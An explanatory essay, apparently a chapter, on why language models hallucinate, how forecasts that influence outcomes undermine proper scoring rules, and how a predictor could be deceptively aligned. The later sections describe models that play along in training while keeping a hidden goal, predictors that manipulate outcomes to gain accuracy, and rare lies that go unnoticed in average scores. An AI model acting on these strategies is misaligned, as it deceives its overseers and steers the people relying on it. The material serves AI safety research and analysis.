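In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, which it probably didn't copy from anyone.

Text prediction alone can produce such errors. A model with no information about someone's birthday does best under the logarithmic score by giving each date a probability of about 1/365. Those probabilities accurately express its ignorance, but a chatbot then samples one continuation and prints it, so the reader sees a definite date without its probability.

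Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on errors. Any language model can double as a classifier that sorts statements into valid and invalid ones, by calling a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They show that

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid statements and random false ones. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from actual frequencies. Training on the logarithmic score tends to make $\delta$ small. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the classifier does badly on those missing from the training text, and the model must therefore make errors too.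 If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

False answers are avoidable despite the bound. A program that answers only from a fixed list of facts and otherwise says "I don't know" never gives one, but it predicts text poorly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes that models can abstain when uncertain.

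Post-training could teach models to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, and abstaining earns 0. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, so abstaining is better.

This affects which models developers keep. Two saved versions of a model might both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One version abstains on those 40 questions and scores 60. The other guesses and scores about 68, so a developer who goes by the ordinary score keeps the guesser. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the guesser would score about 36.

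Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. They propose adding a stated confidence threshold $t$ to the instructions of existing tests, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. For 75% it is 3 points (the preprint says 2, which doesn't match its own formula). Stating the threshold matters because a single model can then be best at every setting, by answering only when it is confident enough. The team would rather change the well-known tests than add new ones for false answers, since developers care most about the well-known scores. A version of the paper appeared in Nature in May 2026 under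 a title that puts the blame more directly: *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees about the tests but describes another pressure. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Post-training on their preferences passes this bias on to the model, and fixing the benchmarks would not remove it.

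A guess is an honest mistake if the network has no internal signal that it is guessing. Networks may often have such a signal, since Kalai and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is right. When the signal exists, a confident answer leaves out something the network had already computed, even though nothing in the system was aiming to mislead anyone.

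### Which faults a better score can fix

Penalizing wrong answers removes the reward for guessing, and so does applying a proper scoring rule to the model's stated confidence. Neither gives the model knowledge it lacks, so a model that is 95% sure of a falsehood will still assert it. It will be penalized for doing so, and training can correct the error.

Copied falsehoods need a different remedy. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that wrong answers can come from reproducing familiar human misconceptions as well as from random guessing. Changing the scoring rule for text prediction won't help with these misconceptions, because the logarithmic score is already proper. It rewards the right probabilities for what the author would write, including false answers such as the swindler's "Plenty."

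Developers would instead have to score the model on whether there is gold in the mine. A good predictor would then treat the swindler's words as evidence about the swindler and give them little weight. Bengio and colleagues try to achieve this by marking claims in the training data according to their source. Someone still has to establish which claims are true, and a misconception shared by everyone who checks would be treated as fact.

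Kalai and colleagues report that post-training already reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Adding good examples to the training text, as Tice and colleagues did, makes a model more likely to play a trustworthy character, though the model is still predicting what that character would say.

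## How a predictor can gain accuracy by changing what it predicts

Predictions about a finished novel can't change its text, but sales forecasts sent to shops, as in the earlier example, can change the sales. When predictions can affect outcomes, a model can reduce its loss by making the outcomes easier to predict, as well as by predicting them more accurately.

In "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019), a short story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, a start-up is building a machine to answer any question about the future. An intern points out that its answers will shape events, because if it predicts that stocks will rise, people will buy them and they will rise. Several different predictions might each come true if the machine announced them, so the founder suggests picking one at random. The intern objects that this leaves the fate of companies and nations to chance. An engineer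 is less worried, because training only nudges each prediction towards what later happened and doesn't depend on what would have happened under a different prediction.

Each of them is partly right, and the details depend on how the developers train the machine. The classical theory of scoring rules can't settle the argument because it assumes that forecasts don't influence the outcomes they predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit version of this assumption to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy.

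### A bank run with three accurate forecasts

Suppose a newspaper's AI system publishes a probability $p$ that a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the number to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the actual chance of a run, $f(p)$, depends on $p$. A forecast is a fixed point if $p = f(p)$, meaning it is still correct after readers react to it.

The example comes from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, where the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A symmetrical version makes the arithmetic easier:

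$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.05)(p-0.5)(p-0.95).$$

The fixed points are now 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. The table shows what happens after the newspaper publishes various forecasts and gives the average logarithmic loss in nats.

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.040 | 0.176 |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.199 |
| 0.30 | 0.251 | 0.570 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
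| 0.70 | 0.749 | 0.570 |
| 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.199 |
| 0.98 | 0.960 | 0.176 |

A forecast of 30% reassures readers a little and brings the chance down to 25%. A forecast of 70% alarms them and pushes it up to 75%. Forecasts of 5%, 50% and 95% are all accurate once published, but even a perfect forecaster has a higher average loss on a coin flip than on a near-certainty. Scoring published forecasts therefore rewards 5% or 95% over 50%, and it rewards both equally, even though the two outcomes are completely different for the bank's customers.

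The first and last rows are stranger. The forecast of 2% is wrong, because the chance of a run after publication is 4%. It still scores better than the accurate forecast of 5%, because publishing a lower number makes a run less likely and the outcome more predictable. The best-scoring forecast is very close to 2%, and one very close to 98% scores equally well. Someone who relied on the 2% forecast would underestimate the risk of a run by half.

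### Why proper scoring rules stop working

The slope of the average loss has two parts:

$$\frac{dL}{dp} = \frac{p-f(p)}{p(1-p)} - f'(p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The first part measures inaccuracy and is zero at a fixed point. The second part comes from influence and is proportional to $f'(p)$, the rate at which the actual chance changes with the forecast. If forecasts have no influence, $f'(p)$ is zero and the best report is the true chance, as usual. At the fixed point of 5%, the first part is zero but the second is about 1.16, so the model can still reduce its loss by lowering its forecast. In this example, 50% is the only fixed point where influence gives the model no incentive to move its forecast, and it has the highest loss of any fixed point.

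Oesterheld and colleagues show that the problem arises for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the logarithmic score. For any such rule, and any fixed point that avoids probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, they construct a world where it is the only fixed point and some other report scores better. This remains true in worlds that dampen the forecast's influence. If $f$ is chosen at random from a reasonably smooth range of possibilities, the best report is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at the edge of the range of possible probabilities.

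The squared-error score, or Brier score, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better. Suppose the only fixed point is 30%, and every ten-point change in the forecast moves the actual chance by 2.5 points in the same direction. The best forecast to report is then 20%, which makes the actual chance 27.5%. Reporting 20% instead of 30% lowers the average score from 0.210 to 0.205. This gain is tiny and comes with an error of 7.5 percentage points, but a good enough optimizer will still report 20%.

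In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated worlds, the best-scoring report was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. These worlds are toy models in which the forecaster has fairly strong influence, so the result is weak evidence about real forecasting. A more useful result is an upper limit on the error. This limit shrinks as the forecaster's influence shrinks, so a forecaster with almost no effect on an event has almost nothing to gain from misreporting it.

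Changing the scoring rule only partly solves the problem. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best report arbitrarily close to the true probability, provided there is a known limit on the forecast's influence. But these rules make the stakes extremely uneven. A human forecaster might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half, and a model trained this way might predict much worse in the range where the stakes are small. The rules also favour the highest or the lowest fixed point over any in between. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had earlier constructed a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, using a model that includes audits, but only for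 binary questions and particular forms of influence.

### Correcting forecasts without rewarding influence

The machine-learning literature on this subject starts largely from *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues. The paper distinguishes performatively optimal models from performatively stable ones. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss once its own effect on the data is counted, like the bank forecaster that reports 2%. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it brings about. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a predictor under a strictly proper score is stable exactly when it reports a fixed point.

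Perdomo and colleagues studied simple retraining, in which developers release a model, collect the resulting data, fit a new model to those data as though they were fixed, and repeat. They showed that if the loss is well behaved and the data respond only weakly to the model, this process converges to a stable point close to the optimal one. Without these conditions, it may not converge, and the stable and optimal points can be far apart.

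In the bank example, each round of retraining replaces the forecast $p$ with $f(p)$. A newspaper that starts at 45% would publish 43.5% next and 9% by the tenth round. One that starts at 55% would reach 91% by the tenth round. This small difference at the start leads to a calm bank in one case and a panic in the other. Yet neither process gains anything from its influence, because each new model treats the latest outcomes as given.

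So the engineer in Demski's story is right that this kind of training doesn't reward the machine for steering, but the intern is also right that something still determines which future results. Here it is the starting point, or whatever accident of training determines it. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than optimizing the choice of fixed point because the process doesn't push towards any particular future, though it doesn't protect against a bad one.

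A model can also give self-fulfilling forecasts without recognising itself in the world it describes. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* considers a predictor that has only a rough, outside view of itself, as it might of any other institution, and suggests that a belief in "superpredictors" could be enough to produce such forecasts. If the predictor believes that a very reliable forecaster is about to publish a number on the bank, it may reason about which numbers would come true if published, without having worked out that it is that forecaster.

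### An accurate report that leaves the reader none the wiser

A system that pursues accuracy can also mislead a person when its forecast has no effect on the event. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) adapts an example by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which an AI system guards a diamond. The diamond is equally likely to be in the vault or gone. The system can see which, but its human operator can't. It can report in plain words whether the diamond is there, or it can give the diamond's coordinates so precisely that the operator can't understand them. The system is rewarded only for accuracy, and only the coordinates count as accurate.

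The system therefore always gives the coordinates. The operator learns nothing, so she guesses right half the time. A plain report would have let her answer correctly every time.

Ward and colleagues count this as an incentive to deceive. Their definition refers only to behaviour, so the system need not want the operator to be wrong. Roughly, the system's best strategy must influence her decision, compared with some other strategy, in a way that would disappear if she could see the diamond for herself. Her decision must also differ from the one she would make if she could see it. She is misled as a side effect of the system pursuing a score that does not measure what she understands.

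Ward, Toni and Belardinelli give a narrower definition in their later paper, *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (2023). Under it, a system deceives someone only if it intends to bring about that person's decision, the person believes something false, and the system doesn't believe it too. Intention here means that the effect on the person was the reason for the system's choice. The vault system would give the coordinates whatever the operator did next, so by this standard it doesn't deceive her, although she is just as badly informed.

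Rewarding the system when the operator guesses correctly works in the vault example, because the diamond stays where it is and a plain report is the best way to help her do that. In the bank example, a similar reward would bring back the original problem, because readers can more easily guess right about a bank that is almost certain to fail than about one that could go either way.

### An experiment on hidden incentives

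A learner doesn't always exploit an incentive that exists in principle. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested which training procedures lead it to do so. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data caused by the system's own behaviour. For example, a recommender that drives away readers with unusual tastes is left with readers who are easier to predict. The researchers call an incentive hidden if a learner doesn't respond to it, even with plenty of training.

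The first test is a simple prediction problem. The learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected loss at the current step. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other becomes easier to predict at the next step. The learner can therefore accept a larger error now in exchange for an easier problem later. Predicting just above 0.5 instead of zero adds about 0.25 to the average squared error on one number, so it lowers the total loss if it reduces the error on the other number by more than that.

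Ordinary gradient descent almost never made the trade. It computes how changing the current prediction would change the current loss, while holding fixed the number being predicted. This calculation leaves out the benefit at the next step. In the bank example, gradient descent on observed outcomes uses only the first part of the slope.

The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The loss function stayed the same, but a learner whose predictions had drifted above 0.5 had an easier problem, so it scored better than the others and was copied. With large populations, the learners often ended up making predictions that changed their own data.

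In a second test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by one point. The researchers set the learner to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should defect every time. The basic method again passed, but population-based training produced a lot of cooperation, particularly with larger populations and more frequent copying.

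One explanation for the cooperation is that training optimizes over more than one step. When the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that optimized total reward over a set number of steps, learners also cooperated, but only when that number was greater than one. This can't be the full explanation, because population-based training produced cooperation even when it evaluated learners on a single step. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step earlier, so cooperation is correlated with good results, and selecting for good results can favor cooperation.

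The team confirmed this second mechanism without an outer loop, using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner ended up cooperating most of the time. This required a contrived setup, including an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without such a start, the learner always defected. Even so, the result means that removing the outer loop doesn't guarantee that the incentive stays hidden.

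A third experiment simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The recommender had to predict what each reader would click on. Showing a reader an article increased her interest in that kind of article, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often, so every recommender changed its audience. Recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner, but they also changed readers' interests faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of reader after a few hundred steps. Population-based training increased the shift only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly accurate before it benefits from the incentive to change its audience.

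Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping. They rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that any benefit a learner created went to the next learner. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with ordinary training, although with ten learners and the shortest interval it still occurred up to 20% of the time. Context swapping didn't work for the news service. The team thinks the copies had become too different for a single recommender to suit them all.

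These were tiny systems. In the first test, the learner could adjust only its two predictions, and none of the learners could have planned anything. The result is useful because it shows that selection can reward influence even when no model represents it. The company in the first section that tested two sales forecasting programs on different shops, and kept the one with the smaller error, was running an outer loop with a population of two. A model capable of internal search could find an influence that improves its accuracy much sooner than these learners did.

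### Removing the reward for influence

The most direct solution is to score only forecasts that nobody saw. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed this in 2017 under the name "counterfactual oracle". After the system answers a question, a random device occasionally seals the answer before anyone can read it. Only sealed answers are scored, once the outcome is known. A forecast that people read can't affect the score, so the system does best by predicting what will happen if nobody sees its answer.

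If the device seals one answer in a hundred, developers need about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored forecasts. They also go without every sealed answer, even when the question is urgent. They could seal answers to important questions less often, but then the system would get less feedback on those questions.

The answers can also become wrong once people read them. Suppose the bank would have a 30% chance of a run if no forecast appeared, and the system correctly answers 30%. The newspaper prints the forecast, readers relax, and the chance drops to 25%. The error is modest here, but it could be very large for a forecast that provokes a strong response, such as an epidemic warning that leads people to stay at home. Training never corrects these errors because it only scores answers that nobody read.

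Rubi Hudson, who co-wrote the paper with the bank example, proposed competition instead. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), two or more forecasters predict what would happen under each decision available to a client, who then picks one. Each forecaster's reward is its score relative to the others', so one forecaster's gain is another's loss. A forecaster that steers the client towards a predictable option gains no advantage, because it makes the problem easier for its rivals too. It is rewarded only for being more accurate than they are about whatever the client does.

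Oesterheld and colleagues have a related result about prediction markets, where traders bet on an event and the price serves as the forecast. If each trader has only a small effect on the price, the market settles close to a fixed point. Both results require competing forecasters with comparable knowledge, since a forecaster that knows much more than its rivals can profit from steering the client towards a question only it can answer. The forecasters also must not collude, and copies of one model may be able to coordinate easily. Competition doesn't determine which fixed point the forecasters reach. If two bank forecasters both move from 50% to 95%, neither gains on the other, so their scores give them no reason to avoid the move.

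The third option is to train only on a fixed set of past records, as Bengio and colleagues require. Then $f'(p)$ is zero for every scored question, and the ordinary guarantee of a proper scoring rule applies again.

Such a predictor can still help with the bank if people ask for the chance of a run supposing that the newspaper publishes 5%, supposing that it publishes 50%, and so on, instead of asking for a single number. Accurate answers give the whole curve $f$. The editors can then see that three forecasts would be self-consistent and print the one with which the bank survives. People thus make the choice that Demski's founder wanted to leave to chance, which will strike some readers as manipulation by the newspaper.

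Fixed records have drawbacks too. They go out of date and may contain few examples of how people react to a forecaster that everyone trusts. In that case, the curve is mostly extrapolation, and developers can't improve it by rewarding the model for how its published forecasts turn out. Scoring the conditional answers after the editors have acted would bring the incentive back, because only the option they chose is tested. Oesterheld and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Othman and Sandholm that experts in this position may do better by mispredicting. Yiling Chen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that the decision-maker could sometimes choose at random, which restores good incentives but means occasionally taking an option that looks bad.

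### How the feedback returns in practice

A developer who trains models on past records will eventually want newer ones, which may contain the effects of the developer's own forecasts. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* quotes the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale on credit scores, which can cause the financial distress they are meant to detect. A low score makes borrowing more expensive, which makes default more likely. The next model is trained on records that include the default, so it predicts default more confidently for similar borrowers.

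Acting on a prediction can also make it false. Krueger and colleagues recall a case in which patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk of pneumonia because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital trusted that prediction and treated them less, the next round of data would show a higher risk. Developers can handle some of these cases by recording who saw which forecast and modelling the forecast as one of the causes of the outcome.

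Retraining on such records is different from rewarding influence, because the new model didn't make the forecasts that shaped the records. The distinction is less clear when a company also bases each generation of models on whichever released version forecast best. Even if each training run uses fixed data, the sequence of runs then works much like population-based training with selection every few months.

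In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 14 billion weights on questions from a prediction market. The model read news headlines, reasoned in writing and gave a probability, and they rewarded it according to the outcome. *Future-as-Label* (2026) took a similar approach with a larger model, using a proper scoring rule as the reward and restricting the model to information available before each event.

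Reinforcement learning has a reputation for producing agents, because it rewards a system for the results of what it does. In this setup, however, the results were already on record before the model made its forecast. A model that says in 2026 that a candidate will win a 2024 election can't gain her a single vote. As far as influence is concerned, these forecasters are in the same position as a model trained by gradient descent on an archive. (Rewarding the written reasoning may have other effects on how a model thinks.)

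A predictor's ability to gain accuracy by changing the outcome depends on whether anyone could have acted on the scored forecast before the outcome was settled, not on the date of the event or the name of the training method.

| What the developers score | Can the scored forecast change the outcome? | What a good score can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to old questions with recorded outcomes | No | Accuracy |
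| Answers to open questions, sealed until the outcome is known | No | Accuracy about a world without the forecast |
| Published answers to open questions | Yes | Accuracy and influence |
| A new model's fit to data that an older model's forecasts affected | No, but the older model's forecasts did | Accuracy about a world the older model helped to shape |

Developers have good reasons to move from the first row to the third. The supply of old questions is limited, and a language model may already have read the answers, which makes it look like a better forecaster than it is. Using questions that haven't been resolved yet solves both problems. A company might then let customers see the forecasts while it waits for the outcomes, or have the model place real bets and reward it for its profits. Those bets can affect the event if they move the market price and other people act on that price.

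The training method matters at that point. A program that records the outcome and then applies gradient descent to the logarithmic loss still treats the outcome as fixed. Standard reinforcement learning raises the probability of whichever forecasts earned high rewards, including those that did so by influencing events, so it follows both parts of the slope in the bank example. Sealing the forecasts until the questions close would prevent this, and the delay would matter little to a company that only wants training data.

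For most questions, the reward for influencing the outcome would be very small. No forecast affects an earthquake, and an unknown forecaster barely affects an election. The reward grows with the number of people who trust the system, so a forecaster could pass every test as an obscure research project and acquire the incentive only after it becomes popular. The incentive would matter most for events in which people react quickly to what they expect others to do, such as bank runs, currency crises and panic buying.

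## Predictors that score well in pursuit of another goal

The forecasters in the previous section influenced events because doing so lowered their loss. A deceptively aligned predictor would have a goal other than lowering its loss, and would forecast accurately only because training changes or discards models that forecast poorly. Scoring its sealed forecasts or its answers to old questions wouldn't expose it, since both would be accurate.

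Hubinger and colleagues illustrated the idea in 2019 with a robot on a three-by-three grid. The developers want the robot to go to corner A, but it has ended up with the goal of reaching corner B as often as possible. It runs five times, and the developers correct it only during the first two runs. Once corrected, it always goes to A. If the robot heads for B in the first run, it gets there only once, whereas if it goes to A in the first two runs, it can go to B in the other three. The robot therefore achieves its own goal more often by behaving, during training, as if it shared the developers' goal.

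### Three conditions, applied to a predictor

This strategy makes sense for the robot only if it meets three conditions, which Hubinger and colleagues propose as necessary for deceptive alignment. First, its goal must extend beyond the current run, or more generally beyond the next update to its weights. A robot that cares only about the current run goes to B immediately, and training corrects it. Second, the robot must have some idea that training selects it for a particular objective, and what that objective is. Third, it must expect the threat of modification to end.

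Training on text prediction does little to produce the first condition, long-range goals, because a model can't make a finished document easier to predict later by accepting a worse prediction now. Hubinger and colleagues thought that such goals would most plausibly come from training that requires them, for instance because an agent's actions have permanent consequences. In their 2023 paper on predictive models, however, they expect a good predictor of people to contain machinery for long-term planning, which gradient descent could later repurpose to serve a goal of the model's own.

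Knowing that it is in training also does little to help a model complete most texts. A model can even predict what a person who knows about it would write without applying that person's knowledge to itself. The 2023 paper nevertheless expects models to develop this knowledge eventually, because it improves some predictions, such as how developers filtered the data, what an AI company will do next, or how a passage continues if an earlier version of the model wrote it. The 2019 paper gives the example of a system that forecasts technology stocks. Its developers might give it data on current AI methods to improve its forecasts, and it could use the same data to work out its own situation.

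The third condition depends on what the model expects, whether or not the expectation is correct. A model that has worked out how developers train AI systems could probably also infer that training runs end. Even without inferring this, a reasonable forecaster gives some probability to any regularity eventually stopping. In the grid example, a robot that can't tell which run it is in could still gamble by heading for B at random. Its best policy is to do so in somewhat more than half of its runs, but this would usually expose it during training.

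A pure predictor also needs some way to benefit from its later freedom. The robot can walk to corner B, but a system that just returns probabilities can advance a goal only through what people do with its answers. This makes many goals harder to pursue, but not those that a well-placed false forecast would serve.

### Why a low loss leaves the goal alone

Gradient descent changes a weight only if changing it would alter the loss, and the loss depends on the weights only through the model's predictions. For a weight $w$ and predictions $q_1, q_2, \dots$ on the training questions,

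$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial q_i}\,\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial w}.$$

Suppose a small change in $w$ would change the model's goal but none of its predictions. Every $\partial q_i/\partial w$ is then zero, so training doesn't move $w$. If the change would also affect some predictions, the first factor averages to zero under a proper scoring rule once the predictions match the true frequencies, as in the rain calculation in the first section. Training therefore corrects an accurate deceptive predictor no more than an accurate honest one. Choosing among checkpoints by held-out loss doesn't distinguish them either, because both have the same loss.

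The 2019 paper describes a model's goal as "crystallizing" at this point. Before then, a model may pursue both its own goal and the training objective, and make mistakes that training can correct. But training could correct them by improving the model's planning rather than changing its goal, until the model stops making mistakes that affect its score.

Rare lies also barely raise a model's average loss. Suppose the evidence supports a 40% chance of some event and a model reports 5%. This adds about 0.56 nats to its expected loss on that question. If the model does this once in a million questions, its average loss rises by less than a millionth of a nat. Training still penalizes the lie if the question is in the dataset, but a developer comparing average scores would not notice it.

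Random drift and a penalty on large weights can both alter a goal that has no effect on predictions. A deceptive model also uses computation to work out what training rewards and whether to keep cooperating, which leaves less for its predictions. Hubinger and colleagues say that this would favour models whose goal is the training objective itself, but they think the extra computation could be small compared with what a difficult task requires.

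### Can the smallest accurate circuit be hostile?

If deception takes extra computation, selecting for small models might eliminate it. Paul Christiano posed a theoretical version of this problem in *Open question* (2018). He asked whether the smallest boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) that predicts a person's behaviour to some level of accuracy could be a "daemon", his term for an optimizer that predicts well only because doing so serves a goal of its own.

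Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that predicts well would not contain a daemon. If a circuit does complicated reasoning to answer "Should I predict well?", and the answer is always yes, one could replace the reasoning with a fixed "yes". The new circuit would be smaller, and it could never decide to stop predicting well. This is hard to prove, because the daemon's reasoning may be so entangled with the useful computation, or even cryptographically scrambled, that no efficient procedure can separate them.

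Evan Hubinger replied that the smallest circuit could be one that learns, and that it could find a deceptive model when it runs. Suppose a circuit must classify images in many different tasks, and receives a few labelled examples each time. Storing a ready-made classifier for every task takes more gates as the number of tasks grows, so at some point the smallest circuit will contain a general learning procedure that finds a classifier when it runs. Suppose also that for one of these tasks the procedure finds a deceptive model. Hubinger combines all the tasks into a single large task, which starts by drawing one of them at random. Performance on the large task is the average performance on the small ones, so the same circuit is still the smallest that does well enough, and it behaves deceptively on some inputs. Christiano's shortcut fails here because the deceptive reasoning appears only in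 the model that the circuit finds, which needn't be minimal, so it can't be cut out of the circuit itself.

The most worrying step in the proof is its assumption that the learning procedure will find a deceptive model for some task. The proof would work just as well with any other property in place of deceptiveness. Critics also asked why the smallest circuit would learn at all, when it could identify the task and apply a good fixed rule. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* doesn't fully accept the proof. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* describes a similar exchange about speed. A sharp penalty on computation might eliminate the extra reasoning that deception needs, but if the tasks are varied enough, both speed and simplicity favour models that learn.

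Another reply applies particularly to predictors. A circuit that predicts the moves of a skilled opponent may have to contain something like that opponent. If the opponent knows which games the circuit is training on, she can play those games one way and later games another, and the circuit's predictions will then fail when she wants them to. In this case the hostile optimizer comes from the thing being predicted. (The next section takes up a related problem, hostile hypotheses in a Bayesian prior.)

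Christiano didn't think his question mattered much in itself, because almost every realistic training method also strongly favours simplicity, and a short description can produce a very large computation. Whether simplicity favours a deceptive predictor over an honest one is a separate question.

### Why prediction may be an easy goal to learn

The usual argument for expecting deceptive alignment assumes that the intended goal is hard to describe. Suppose developers want an assistant that satisfies human preferences. Any capable model, whether honest or deceptive, needs a good understanding of the world. Beyond that understanding, an honest assistant needs a description of human preferences, or at least of where to find them in its picture of the world. A deceptive one needs only a simple long-term goal, since it can work out what its trainers want each time it runs. If training favours models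 with shorter descriptions, the deceptive model has an advantage.

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2023 that this advantage mostly disappears for predictors. Nearly all the difficulty of predicting text lies in understanding the world that produced it. Once a model has this understanding, the instruction to minimize the loss should be almost trivial to encode, so an honest predictor may have as short a description as a deceptive one.

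Suppose, as a simplification, that each extra bit of description halves the chance that training picks a model. If the honest assistant's goal takes 30 more bits to describe than the deceptive model's, training is about a billion times more likely to pick the deceptive model. If the honest predictor's goal takes no more bits than the deceptive model's, training is equally likely to pick the predictor or the deceptive model. The numbers are only illustrative, but the gap between the two cases is why the argument depends so heavily on the length of the goal.

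The 2023 paper considers another scenario, in which the order of events matters more than the final length. A model first acquires a rough goal that does fairly well in training, such as writing grammatical sentences. It then learns what the real objective is before gradient descent has corrected the rough goal, so it can perform well while keeping that goal. This scenario also requires an objective that is hard to learn. If the objective is as simple as prediction, there is less time in which the model understands it but still has the rough goal.

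### What the simplicity argument assumes

A complete description of a predictor's goal has to specify both that it minimizes the loss and what it is predicting. Hubinger and colleagues call the second part the predictor's "camera", meaning the process that turns events in the world into data. For a language model, the camera might record whatever appeared on certain websites between 2015 and 2022. Many possible cameras would produce the same training data but differ in unusual cases, such as a text from a future in which no people are left to collect data. An honest predictor has to encode one way of extending its camera to those cases.

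An honest predictor has to contain a description of its "camera", the process that collects the data it predicts. A deceptive model can partly avoid this extra description, because it can work out whenever it runs which answer would best serve its goal. But it needs a camera of its own to track progress toward that goal. A model whose goal is to make paperclips, for example, needs some way to count them. The comparison therefore depends on which camera takes fewer bits to describe, and Hubinger and colleagues offer no measurements. They suggest that developers make their data collection as straightforward as possible, so that the honest camera is easy to describe.

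The argument also assumes that training favours short descriptions of this kind, and that a model has a goal distinct from the rest of its computation. Critics of the case for deceptive alignment dispute both assumptions. If they are right, we learn little from comparing the lengths, but a hidden goal is also less likely.

The argument covers only models that developers train to predict. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward answers that people rate highly, changes the comparison. The resulting model might still be a predictor, but of the text a very helpful author would write. Hubinger and colleagues find this plausible but uncertain, because training might produce an agent instead. The pretrained model could already model how a helpful agent makes decisions, and gradient descent might keep the agent's optimization process while discarding everything else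 the model had learned about the agent. Or describing the right kind of helpful author might take more bits than describing an agent that has a simple goal and works out how to get high ratings.

They suggest continuing to train the model on ordinary text, or penalizing it for moving too far from the pretrained model's predictions, so that it has to remain a capable general predictor. They expect this to work better if a model's starting point strongly shapes what it becomes.

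The forecasting language models that Turtel and colleagues trained on recorded outcomes are an intermediate case. Rewarding the models' written reasoning could favour planning within that reasoning, but it did not directly favour goals that extend beyond it. An agent rewarded for weeks of work in the world is much closer to meeting the first condition.

### How many goals would motivate good predictions?

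Deceptive goals may be likely as a group even if each one is less likely than honest prediction, because there may be many of them. In the simplified calculation above, a thousand deceptive goals that each take ten more bits than the prediction goal would together be about as likely as the prediction goal. A model that wants to make paperclips or prove theorems would have reason to predict well if it expected to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, makes this counting argument in a report on scheming, his term for performing well in training to gain power later. He argues that many different goals would motivate scheming, while a non-scheming model needs a fairly specific goal to score well, so training should be more likely to produce a schemer, other things equal.

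Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning makes a false prediction about neural networks. Their example is a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong, so counting functions would lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems, but real networks learn to add.

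Networks can also fail in this way. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained image classifiers to do badly on held-out data. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on the held-out data. They were often close in weight space to the network that ordinary training finds, which classified 98.5% of held-out cases correctly. Gradient descent evidently doesn't pick at random from all the networks that fit the data.

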